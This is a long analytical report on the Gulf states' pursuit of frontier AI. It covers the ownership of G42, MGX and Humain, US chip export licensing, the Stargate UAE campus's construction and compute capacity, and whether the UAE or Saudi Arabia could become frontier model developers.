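# The Gulf states' route to frontier AI through capital and US chip deals

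## The Gulf companies, the chips, and what reaching the AI frontier means

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are oil-exporting monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula that have both made artificial intelligence (AI) a national project. They are building data centers, buying American AI chips, taking stakes in American AI companies and training their own language models. The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, but its AI effort belongs almost entirely to Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate and the one with most of the oil.

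A frontier AI model is one at or near the best general capability that any developer has reached at the time, so the standard keeps rising. A model that would have led the world two years ago may be ordinary now. The best-known frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American companies with large research staffs. The Gulf states have money, land and energy, but few AI researchers of their own. They also need the US government's approval to get the leading chips, because American companies design them and US law governs who abroad may have them.

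### The companies and their owners

The central Emirati company is G42, which sells AI and cloud services and leads the construction of a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It began in 2018 under Royal Group, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan's conglomerate, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's state-owned investment funds, gained a stake in 2020 by merging two of its technology companies into G42. The American private equity firm Silver Lake paid $800 million for a stake in 2021. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024 and took a board seat, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Sheikh Tahnoun still controls the company, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

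Two G42 subsidiaries matter for the chips. Core42 (2026) says it provides sovereign cloud and AI infrastructure, meaning computing services for governments and companies that want their data to stay under their own country's law. Khazna builds and runs data centers. Khazna (2025) named G42 as its majority shareholder when MGX and Silver Lake bought minority stakes in March 2025.

MGX is the investor of the group. Abu Dhabi launched it with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*), and it now holds stakes in several American AI developers. Its initial funding was new capital from the Abu Dhabi government, according to people who spoke to The Edge Malaysia. It has since raised a $49 billion fund that drew interest from investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe (Nagraj, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn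 for new fund*), so not all the money it invests comes from oil.

The remaining two Abu Dhabi institutions do research. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which developed the Falcon language models, belongs to the emirate's Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body. The government founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in 2019 to train AI specialists, and its staff also build language models.

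Saudi Arabia has given most of these tasks to one company, Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), launched in May 2025. Humain builds data centers, develops the Arabic language model Allam, sells AI products and buys stakes in other companies. It is also preparing to offer shares to the public, though Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) gives no date for the sale.

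On the Emirati side, the division of labor is partly an appearance, because Sheikh Tahnoun chairs most of the bodies involved. He is the UAE's national security adviser, the deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the country's president. He chairs G42, whose board includes Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Both attended the year-end meeting described in the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*. Sheikh Tahnoun also chairs MGX. When it started, Al Mubarak was to be vice chairman and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, a director. TRENDS MENA reported that the president also made Sheikh Tahnoun chairman of the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which by law develops Abu Dhabi's policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment. His other chairmanships include the UAE's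 largest bank, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?*.

The person who heads the emirate's AI policy also chairs the company that buys the chips and the fund that buys shares in American developers, and he advises the president on the security questions that most worry US officials. This makes bargaining quick. After the war with Iran began in February 2026, he approached the White House directly, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by TNW. In July the United States eased its export rules for the UAE. His reach has limits, however. In early 2026 the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled, took charge of a new wealth fund that absorbed a $263 billion sovereign investor, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Builds a New Deal Machine Around Its Crown Prince* (2026).

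It also makes "the state" and "the company" hard to tell apart. Treating G42 and MGX as arms of Abu Dhabi is mostly harmless when asking who makes decisions, but quite misleading when asking who may legally receive an American chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, approved the UAE's government agencies in July 2026 but explicitly excluded state-owned corporations, so it had to list G42 and Core42 by name. The terms are in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

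### What it takes to train a frontier model

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text and performs tasks well, and inference is running the finished model for users. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so most frontier developers guard theirs closely. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

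Both training and inference use compute, or calculating capacity. Engineers measure a training run by its total number of FLOP, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For an ordinary language model a rule of thumb gives the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

A token is a word or a piece of one. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the weight should change takes about four more. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

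This work runs on GPUs, chips that carry out very many such operations at once. The Gulf deals of 2025 and 2026 involve Nvidia's GB300 generation. In November 2025 the United States authorized G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, subject to security and reporting conditions, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

The 35,000 chips in such an allotment could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, between 800 and 900 times the total used to train GPT-3. This assumes that each chip has a nominal speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, and that the developer gets 40 percent of that in practice. The estimate could be off by a factor of two or three, partly because Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module that holds two GPUs. If the Commerce Department was counting modules,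 the figure doubles.

In theory, then, the first large approval already gave each company enough computing power for a very large training run, but developing a frontier model takes considerably more. Developers also use the same machines for trial runs that help them design the final run, for further training on particular tasks, and for answering users' questions every day after release.

Unless BIS has exempted the buyer, buying the chips requires an export license, which is US government permission to sell particular controlled goods to a particular foreign buyer. The controls still apply after a chip leaves the United States, covering both resale to another foreign country and transfer between users in the same country. Here they are mainly meant to prevent diversion, in which chips or their computing power reach a user the US government has barred, especially in China. Since July 2026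 BIS has let certain organizations in the UAE, called approved entities, receive advanced AI chips without a license.

Chips need electricity, and builders describe an AI site by the power it can draw. A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor. The first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus costs $30 billion, The Straits Times reports. Gulf wealth looks more limited at this scale than one might expect. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single funding round and Anthropic raised $65 billion in another, according to Varghese, while MGX's entire first fund is $49 billion. Abu Dhabi has more money than MGX (Mubadala alone has $385 billion), but so far the American developers have had no trouble raising sums of the same order, some of them from the Gulf.

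The remaining inputs are people and data. Researchers design the model, choose the mix of data, decide which small experiments to trust, and notice when an expensive training run is going wrong. Much of what they know never appears in published papers, so a newcomer has to hire experienced researchers or learn slowly. The data include text, code, problems with checkable answers, and human judgments of the model's replies. Any developer with money can get most of this, wherever it is based, although good Arabic text is much scarcer than good English text.

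### Developer, shareholder, host, controller

A headline about the chips the Emirates "have" or the AI company they "own" can refer to any of four positions. The developer chooses the model's design and data, runs the training and holds the finished weights. A shareholder owns part of the developer. The host supplies the land, buildings and power for the machines, and its law applies on the site. The controller decides what the machines run.

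Control is harder to define. A workable test is who could start a different job on the machines tomorrow. By that test, a company that rents a cluster of GPUs controls it for as long as the lease lasts, whoever bought the chips. Other parties may have real power to stop a job without being able to start one. The landlord can cut off the electricity, and the US government can withdraw its permission.

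In practice, different parties can hold these roles. TII trained Falcon on the infrastructure of Amazon's cloud business, according to Amazon. The Emirati institute developed the model and controlled the machines for the length of the rental, but an American company owned them. The opposite arrangement appeared in October 2025, when Washington cleared chips for American companies operating in the UAE, such as Oracle, but not yet for G42. G42 plainly valued owning chips more than hosting them, and its spokesperson replied that it could safely house the most advanced chips and also own them, as reported in Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*.

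G42 even sells a service that separates where systems are located from who controls them. Under its Digital Embassies scheme, which G42 (2026) announced at Davos, a government keeps full legal authority over data and systems hosted in another country. If Abu Dhabi can host a foreign ministry's servers without having a say over them, it can host an American laboratory's servers on the same terms.

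If an American company trains its next model in a data center near Abu Dhabi, built by an Emirati company and run on Emirati electricity, the UAE is only the host. The American company's staff choose the design and the data and decide what runs, so the developer and controller are both American. The US government holds a veto over the hardware, and Saudi Arabia has no role. If MGX owns shares in the American company, the UAE is also a shareholder, but that would be true wherever the training took place.

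When the UAE and US governments unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus, they said that G42 would build it, American companies would help operate it, and its compute would go to American hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest cloud services) and approved cloud providers, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A draft of the wider chip deal set aside one-fifth of the chips for G42 and the rest for American companies building in the UAE, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025).

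The case is hard because the model's weights are stored in the UAE during training. A host that copied them could run a frontier model without having developed one. The host could also seize the building, but it would gain only one generation of hardware and very likely lose every later shipment. Seizure is therefore a weaker threat than it looks, though it is part of the reason the United States places security conditions on such sites.

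If G42 owns the chips and rents them out, the American tenant controls them until the lease ends. After that, G42 can use them itself, including to train a model. This is the most likely way for hosting chips to lead to developing models, if it ever does. But G42's own position is in doubt. It and Core42 must become US companies by April 6, 2027 or reapply for their approved status, and G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TNW. Such a sale would keep the chips coming and would probably give the new owners control of them. The UAE would be left hosting the chips and holding a minority stake in its own national champion. Other Emirati buyers would remain. BIS set no end date for the UAE government's agencies, and it intends to look favorably on license applications involving MGX.

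Even without a sale, the US expects some oversight of G42's clusters. Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that the company had agreed to build a monitoring system that would let American officials check that nobody was using the clusters in breach of US export rules. By the test above, G42 would still control those machines, but it would be monitored by a government with the power to stop G42's supplies.

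The second hard case is a Gulf fund that owns a tenth of a leading laboratory. The state behind the fund, the UAE for MGX or Saudi Arabia for the PIF, is a shareholder and holds none of the other roles. The developer and controller are American, and so is the host if the machines are in the United States. A tenth of the votes is not enough to elect a board, but the fund is certain to get a tenth of any gain or loss. The gains can be very large. Varghese writes that MGX told Bloomberg its stake in Anthropic showed an unrealized profit of about $20 billion on November 19, 2026. A tenth is also a generous assumption, because at the $965 billion valuation of Anthropic's last private round it would have cost $96.5 billion, nearly twice the size of MGX's first fund.

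A minority shareholder's influence depends on its contract as much as on the size of its stake. Microsoft is only a minority shareholder in G42, but its investment came with a board seat and rights to audit how G42 uses the technology. Yet BIS still does not count G42 as an American company, even though Microsoft and Silver Lake have held stakes in it for years. By that standard, a Gulf fund that owns a tenth of an American laboratory has not made it a Gulf laboratory. MGX also holds stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI at once, and it is hard to see any of them sharing its training methods with a part-owner of its two rivals. Although someone would still have to build a laboratory in the Gulf, the profits from these stakes could help pay for it, which is a reason to hold them.

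### The argument for a Gulf frontier developer

The optimistic case can be set out in five steps.

1. Frontier capability comes mainly from compute.
2. Money and energy can buy compute.
3. Washington will keep allowing the purchase.
4. Researchers can be hired or replaced.
5. So a Gulf state can become a frontier developer.

The conclusion, step 5, is only about a Gulf state's role as a developer. It would still be false if that state hosted half the world's training runs and owned a tenth of every laboratory in California. The argument has no separate premise about data because money buys most of the data a developer needs, and step 4, on researchers, covers the skill of choosing it.

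The first premise would be weaker if developers with similar amounts of compute kept producing models of very different quality, or if a developer with a small fraction of the leaders' compute kept level with them. The second finding would lower the price of entry, but it would also devalue the one thing the Gulf states have more of than most other newcomers.

The second premise is false if sovereign funds cannot buy chips, power equipment or finished buildings in time at any price they can afford. It is also false if the sites cannot be kept running once they are built. This is a real risk, since Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026.

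If Washington refused to renew G42's status in April 2027, that would be strong evidence against the third premise, though it would not be decisive while other Emirati buyers kept their access. Saudi Arabia has to be assessed separately because the July 2026 rule applied only to the UAE. The premise could also fail if Washington kept approving every shipment but required the buyer to be American. Sales figures would still look strong, but the Gulf states would have bought very little compute of their own.

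A Gulf laboratory that had ample chips and paid top salaries, yet stayed well behind the leaders through several generations of models, would be strong evidence that money alone cannot secure the researchers needed. Another hope is that AI systems will soon replace researchers by doing much of the research themselves. That hope would be misplaced if such systems helped most where the best researchers already are, or if the companies that made the strongest systems kept them for their own use.

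Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the Gulf state also controls the compute it pays for and uses it for training, and neither is guaranteed. A prudent fund manager with 100,000 GPUs might well prefer to lease them to American tenants for a steady rent rather than spend months of GPU time and a great deal of money on a model that may turn out second-rate.

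## How much computing the Abu Dhabi campus will hold, and who will use it

The UAE-US AI Campus, the largest computing project in the Gulf, is planned to hold 5 gigawatts of data centers. The first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE, and Khazna has so far finished the buildings for 200 megawatts of it. Anyone who wants to train a model on the campus in 2027 will probably have to do it with those 200 megawatts, not the 5 gigawatts that politicians quote.

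### The campus and the cluster inside it

The US and UAE presidents unveiled the campus in May 2025. The US Department of Commerce said the site would cover 10 square miles (26 square kilometers) and run on nuclear, solar and gas power. From there, American cloud companies could serve the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 kilometers. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) gives the area as 19.2 square kilometers, about a quarter less.

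Emirati authorities have been revising the plan since the Iranian attacks, and The Straits Times reports that everything after the first gigawatt will probably be spread across several sites in the country. That would matter little for inference, since a single site can handle each user's request. Training one model across distant sites is harder because the machines have to exchange results constantly. Five gigawatts spread across the country would therefore be less useful to a developer planning one enormous training run than five gigawatts in one place.

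Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank, builds AI data centers. The Abu Dhabi cluster is its first site outside the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a deal for a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with 200 megawatts expected to go live in 2026, and for Emirati investment in Stargate's American sites.

Khazna, G42's data center subsidiary, is building the cluster. Nvidia supplies the GB300 systems, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster, according to TechGist Africa's *G42’s Stargate UAE*. The other partners are SoftBank and the networking equipment maker Cisco. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's public directory of large data centers, lists OpenAI as the user and G42 as the likely owner of the chips.

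At OpenAI's main American site, in Abilene, Texas, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. If Oracle also owned the chips in Abu Dhabi, G42 would have land, power and empty halls after the tenant left, but no aging chips to train on.

The gigawatt is usually quoted at $30 billion, but Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion, including $7.6 billion for the first 200 megawatts. The two figures may not cover the same things, and the price of chips that Nvidia has yet to ship is unknown. At Epoch's rate of about $38 million per megawatt, all 5 gigawatts would cost about $190 billion, roughly half of Mubadala's holdings. Abu Dhabi could perhaps find that much, but it would be strange to spend it without tenants who had promised to pay rent. Emirati leaders were already looking for more tenants in May 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's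 *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*.

### Construction up to December 2026

In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Mubadala's chief executive, told a conference that the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. The National reported that more than 5,000 workers were then on the site. Khazna missed that date. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna announced in early December 2026 that it had finished the two buildings and was starting to commission them. Commissioning means testing the power, cooling and other systems before full operation. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, another of the seven emirates. That building is not part of the campus, and Epoch AI records it as more than a year late.

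Epoch put the running capacity of Stargate UAE at zero when it updated its entry on November 18, 2026. Its timeline shows both buildings operating on December 1, but that is a forecast, and the newest satellite image it uses is from November 2025. It is unclear whether Khazna's customers have any chips installed yet.

Abilene is a rough guide to the timing. Its third and fourth buildings looked complete from above about two months before Epoch judged them to be running, and its first building took about three months from the first delivery of chips to full operation. On that pattern, the Abu Dhabi buildings could be working by February or March 2027 if the chips arrive on time. G42's approved status under the US export rules is secure only until early April, and a delay of even a few weeks could push the start of operations past that date.

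The pace of building has been good. Contractors began clearing land in Abu Dhabi in June 2025, and Khazna had finished two buildings 18 months later. Abilene's first two buildings, which have almost exactly the same capacity, took 16 and 19 months from land clearing to full operation. If commissioning takes a few months, the Emirati site will be perhaps three months slower, even though Iran was firing missiles and drones at the country during part of the construction. This is decent evidence for the second premise of the optimistic case, that money and energy can buy compute.

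Abilene went from two working buildings to eight in under a year because its builders were putting up the later ones while they finished the first. In Abu Dhabi, by contrast, Epoch saw no clear sign of further buildings in November 2025, and Khazna was only starting to mobilize for the next phase in December 2026, according to its statement that month. Epoch's estimate that the full gigawatt will be running in January 2028 assumed an earlier start. If the remaining buildings take 18 months each and all begin at once, the full gigawatt will be running in mid-2028. G42 expected in October 2025 to need three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025), and the resulting date of autumn 2028 now looks safer.

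### From megawatts to training runs

Builders announce a campus's power, but a developer needs to know how many GPUs it will run and how fast they will work. Converting power into these figures takes three steps.

The first step is to estimate the power each GPU needs, including its share of the surrounding server. The B300s in Humain's plan of October 2026 are the right comparison, since they belong to the same generation as the GB300. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) lists 14 megawatts for about 6,000 B300s, or 2.3 kilowatts each, and 70 megawatts for about 21,000 GPUs of the later Vera Rubin generation, or 3.3 kilowatts each. The average across all 27,000 or so GPUs is 3.1 kilowatts, at which 200 megawatts would run about 64,000, but this average is unsuitable because it mixes the two generations.

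A second source gives a slightly lower figure. SpaceX said in a securities filing that one group of 110,000 GB300s at its Memphis site used 220 megawatts, or 2.0 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets that as the power of the GPU servers alone, so other equipment probably adds to the total. At 2.0 to 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, 200 megawatts is enough for about 86,000 to 100,000 GB300s.

The second step is to estimate each chip's speed. Epoch AI measures sites in H100-equivalents, named after an older Nvidia GPU. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines one H100-equivalent as 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit numbers but faster to process. Epoch's figures for the Memphis site count each GB300 as about two and a half H100s, so a GB300 performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ of these operations per second. Chips of this kind run at about half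 that speed, or 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, on the 16-bit numbers common in training.

Third, no cluster reaches its nominal speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Assume that the developer gets 35 percent. Then, with 86,400 seconds in a day,

days of training = training FLOP ÷ (number of GPUs × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 86,400)

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 300 times the total for GPT-3, would take 38 days on the 35,000 GPUs that Washington licensed to G42 in November 2025, if the developer achieved 35 percent of the chips' peak throughput. At 40 percent, it would take 33 days.

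| Cluster | GPUs | Time for a 10²⁶ FLOP run | FLOP available in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42's license of November 2025 | 35,000 | 38 days | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| First 200 megawatts | 86,000 to 100,000 | 13 to 15 days | 5.9 to 6.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Full gigawatt, all GB300s | 430,000 to 500,000 | about 3 days | 2.9 to 3.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Full gigawatt, newer chips in the later buildings | about 2 million H100-equivalents | under 2 days | 5.4 × 10²⁷ |

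The last row uses Epoch's projection, in which the later 800 megawatts provide about three-quarters more computing per megawatt than the first 200, presumably because newer chips will do more with the same power.

The 90-day column is a better measure than the training times, which should not be taken literally in the lower rows. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so beyond some point adding GPUs hardly shortens training. A developer with a gigawatt would instead train a larger model, or several at once.

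These figures are for a machine that works on one job without interruption, but in practice GPUs fail. If each GPU failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 would lose about 55 a day. A single failure can stop the whole run until engineers restart it from the last saved copy of the weights. Good engineering keeps the losses small, but few people have that skill.

Cooling could matter more, depending on whether Khazna's 200 megawatts is the power for the computers alone or for the whole site. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI assumes by default that a whole site draws 20 to 40 percent more power than reaches its computers. Epoch treats the 200 megawatts as power for computers, and Khazna's reference to computing capacity suggests the same. If it were the total for the site, the two buildings would hold only about 62,000 to 83,000 GB300s.

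Training a model also requires trial runs, most of which produce nothing useful. If they used three times as much compute as the final run, the whole program would occupy the first 200 megawatts for about two months, compared with two weeks for the final run alone. An inexperienced laboratory would probably need more trial runs.

Inference is the largest omission because it runs continuously. A company with as many users as OpenAI can use almost any number of GPUs to answer their requests. However, doing part of the training on 8-bit numbers can reduce the number of GPUs needed, because it makes training up to twice as fast.

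The first phase still looks large enough for a competent developer to train a very large model there, given two or three months of undisturbed use. The harder part for an Emirati laboratory would be getting that time.

Getting the GPUs is a smaller worry, though not a trivial one. Epoch AI notes that reported export agreements would let G42 or Oracle acquire about 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. That is roughly what the first two buildings hold. At that rate, filling the gigawatt with GB300s would take five years, so chip supply could have delayed the project more than construction did. The July 2026 license exemption may have removed this limit for as long as G42 keeps the exemption.

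### How the cluster compares with American sites

Epoch AI ranks SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest AI data center now operating. The table compares Stargate UAE with the five largest sites by power, all in the United States.

| Site | Power for computers (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 |
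| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 |
| Stargate UAE, first phase (not yet running in mid-November 2026) | 200 | 253,000 |
| Stargate UAE, complete (projected) | 1,000 | 2,021,000 |

The figures in the table are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch expects about four in five of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so adjacent sites in the table could easily be in the wrong order. Errors of that size are much too small to explain the gap between the first phase in Abu Dhabi and the American sites. When the first phase starts up, it will have about a sixth of the compute of Colossus 2 and a quarter of Abilene's.

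Power alone is a poor guide to a data center's computing capacity. Amazon's New Carlisle site draws more power than Oracle's Abilene site but has less computing capacity, by Epoch's measure, because Amazon mostly installs its own Trainium chips while Oracle uses Nvidia's. A Gulf state with plenty of energy but access only to weaker chips would therefore have to build considerably more to get the same capacity.

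The first phase in Abu Dhabi would have been the world's largest single computing site in the spring of 2025. The record was 200,000 H100-equivalents that February and 300,000 that June, according to Epoch AI. It has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. OpenAI, which rents all its computing, used 0.2 gigawatts in total at the end of 2023 and 0.6 a year later, Epoch AI reports. The two Emirati buildings match the 2023 total in power, and their chips are much better than those OpenAI had then.

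The finished gigawatt would have more computing capacity than any site now running, and over a third more than Colossus 2, but it should be compared with the sites of 2028. Epoch AI lists five American data centers that should each reach between about 1,500 and 2,300 megawatts in 2027 or 2028. One of them, in New Mexico, is another Stargate site for OpenAI, with a planned 1,750 megawatts. OpenAI will therefore have a larger site in its own country where it could train its largest models.

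Only the full 5 gigawatts would set the Emirates apart from other countries. The 99 data centers that Epoch AI tracks have a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. The whole campus would be equal to nearly a third of that, and the first phase to a little over 1 percent. The total will be far larger by the time anyone builds the other 4 gigawatts.

A single site can also serve several companies, so its size is only an upper limit on what any one of them can train there. At Colossus 2, for example, SpaceXAI owns the chips and develops its own models, yet Anthropic, a direct competitor, is among the site's users. An owner can evidently choose to rent computing to a rival rather than use it for its own experiments, and G42 has a much smaller lab than SpaceXAI, so it needs less computing for its own work.

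### How much an Emirati developer could use

The official terms leave little room for Emirati model training, since they reserve the compute for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. Core42, G42's cloud company, might count as an approved provider. It could then sell computing time to TII or MBZUAI, or G42 could use the time itself. But the US Department of Commerce's description of the campus mentions no capacity set aside for Emirati training. It describes American companies using the site to offer services to the surrounding region, which is inference rather than training.

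The location also suits inference better than training, which gains nothing from being near users because no user is waiting for a response. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog describes the Emirates as betting that American technology companies will want servers close to users in Africa and India, but it calls the gain in transmission time slight. A rough calculation supports this. Light travels about 200,000 kilometers per second in optical fiber, so a signal takes 16 milliseconds to travel 3,200 kilometers and about 70 to travel the perhaps 14,000 kilometers from Texas to India. Serving an Indian user from Abu Dhabi would therefore save roughly a tenth of a second on the round trip, while a model often takes many seconds to write its answer.

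Emirati institutions will use the cluster as customers. The Straits Times reports that Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished gigawatt could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the world's most advanced models. OpenAI promised to make the UAE the first country to enable its chatbot, ChatGPT, nationwide. Nationwide access to ChatGPT may well be the most useful thing ordinary Emiratis get from the project, but it does not make the UAE a developer or controller of AI.

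If G42 got one-fifth of Stargate UAE's chips, the share in the draft chip agreement of 2025, it would have 17,000 to 20,000 GB300s in the first phase. The same split may not apply to Stargate UAE, but it is a reasonable figure for an estimate. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on those chips would take between two and three months, not counting trial runs. One-fifth of the full gigawatt would be 200 megawatts, and the same run would take about two weeks. An Emirati laboratory with a modest share could therefore train a model with that much computing, but it would be competing with American developers that can use five or ten times as many chips for the same job.

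OpenAI's announcement did not disclose the rent, the length of the lease, who owns the chips or whether OpenAI takes the whole gigawatt. Those terms matter more to the Emirates' prospects as a developer than the megawatts. If G42 owns the chips and the lease is short, OpenAI would pay for the first years and then leave a cluster that an Emirati laboratory could use. Under a long lease, G42 would not control how its machines were used until they were outdated. Even two years is long, because if the record for the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would grow more than tenfold in that time, while the first phase stayed the same size.

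G42 may have a better chance of training on its own machines outside the campus. The 100-megawatt building in Ajman could run about 43,000 to 50,000 GB300s, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in roughly a month. G42 would have to fill the building with its own chips and rent none of the capacity to customers during the run. At Epoch's rate of $38 million per megawatt, a fully equipped site of that size costs about $3.8 billion, which Abu Dhabi can easily afford if it is willing to give up the rental income.

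## Saudi Arabia's plan through Humain

Humain is seven years younger than G42 and has announced far more capacity than it has built. By December 2026 it had some AI machines running for customers and planned to add up to 84 megawatts by mid-2027. Its target for 2030 is 3,000 megawatts. That gap is normal for a company 19 months old, but who will fund the remaining construction is less clear, because the PIF has begun telling its companies to find money elsewhere.

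### From launch to share sale

The PIF launched Humain in May 2025 alongside a large chip deal with NVIDIA, which described plans for data centers of up to 500 megawatts over five years, starting with a supercomputer of 18,000 GB300s. That October, Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said he aimed to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. That month Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, also signed non-binding terms to buy a large minority stake in Humain, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's report on the deal's closing (2026).

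The biggest announcements came in November 2025, around Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to the White House. Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data center with Humain for his AI company, xAI, in which Humain holds a stake. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) recounts that the US Commerce Department authorized the first 35,000 chips within hours of an investment forum that Musk and the crown prince attended.

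Amin started hiring a team in September 2026 to prepare the share sale (Martin, 2026, *HUMAIN prepares to go public*). The hiring does not commit Humain to either the Saudi or the Nasdaq listing (CairoScene, 2026, *HUMAIN Begins Early IPO Preparation for Saudi & Nasdaq Listings*). Aramco completed its purchase on November 1 and now owns 49 percent of Humain, while the PIF owns 51 percent.

Humain raised its 2030 target for AI computing capacity that autumn. In early September it planned to have 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and over 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). Two months later the 2030 target was 3 gigawatts, according to the press release reproduced in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026).

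Part of the jump may arise because the lower figure covers only computing, while the higher one covers whole data centers, which also need power for cooling. Humain's state lender wants sites to draw no more than 1.4 times the power of their computers, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). At that ratio, 1.9 gigawatts of computing needs about 2.7 gigawatts in all, so the difference in what is measured probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

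Either target is steep by Saudi standards. All the kingdom's data centers had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 in 2021, according to official figures that Hancock cites. That is an increase of about 400 megawatts in roughly five years. Humain alone would have to add more than 700 megawatts a year to reach 3 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

### Announcements and deliveries

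The sizes in this table come mostly from company announcements, and "up to" is doing a lot of work in them.

| Project | Announced size | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chip purchases (November 2025) | Up to 600,000 GPUs over three years, in Saudi Arabia and the United States | First US authorization covered up to 35,000; deliveries unclear |
| xAI data center (November 2025) | 500 megawatts | Still a plan in mid-November |
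| AMD and Cisco venture | Up to 1 gigawatt by 2030 | First systems live by August 31, 2026; size unclear |
| Amazon "AI Zone" in Riyadh | Up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs | Amazon's Saudi cloud project was due to launch in 2026; number of GPUs unclear |
| Nvidia expansion (October 2026) | Up to 84 megawatts, about 27,000 GPUs | First 14 megawatts due to start by the end of 2026, the other 70 in mid-2027 |
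| Oxagon campus, with the developer DataVolt | 100 megawatts | Under construction; due in 2028 |
| Al-Saad data center, Riyadh | 100 megawatts, with an option for 200 | Humain was seeking a builder in October |

The 600,000 chips are the least certain item. Quantum Zeitgeist's *HUMAIN Expands NVIDIA Partnership for AI Infrastructure* describes a plan covering two countries, and the Saudi share is unknown. That many GB300s would need 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts at 2.0 to 2.3 kilowatts each, the range used above for Stargate UAE. One of the plan's three years has passed. The October expansion is less than 5 percent of the total, and EconoTimes notes that Humain did not say whether those chips count toward its earlier targets or add to them.

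The xAI site is hard to assess. A year after Musk announced it, Hancock still described it in the future tense. Quantum Zeitgeist mentions a Saudi data center of more than 500 megawatts, probably the same one, with about 18,000 GB300s. Those chips would draw only about 40 megawatts, so more than nine-tenths of the site's capacity would depend on later chip orders.

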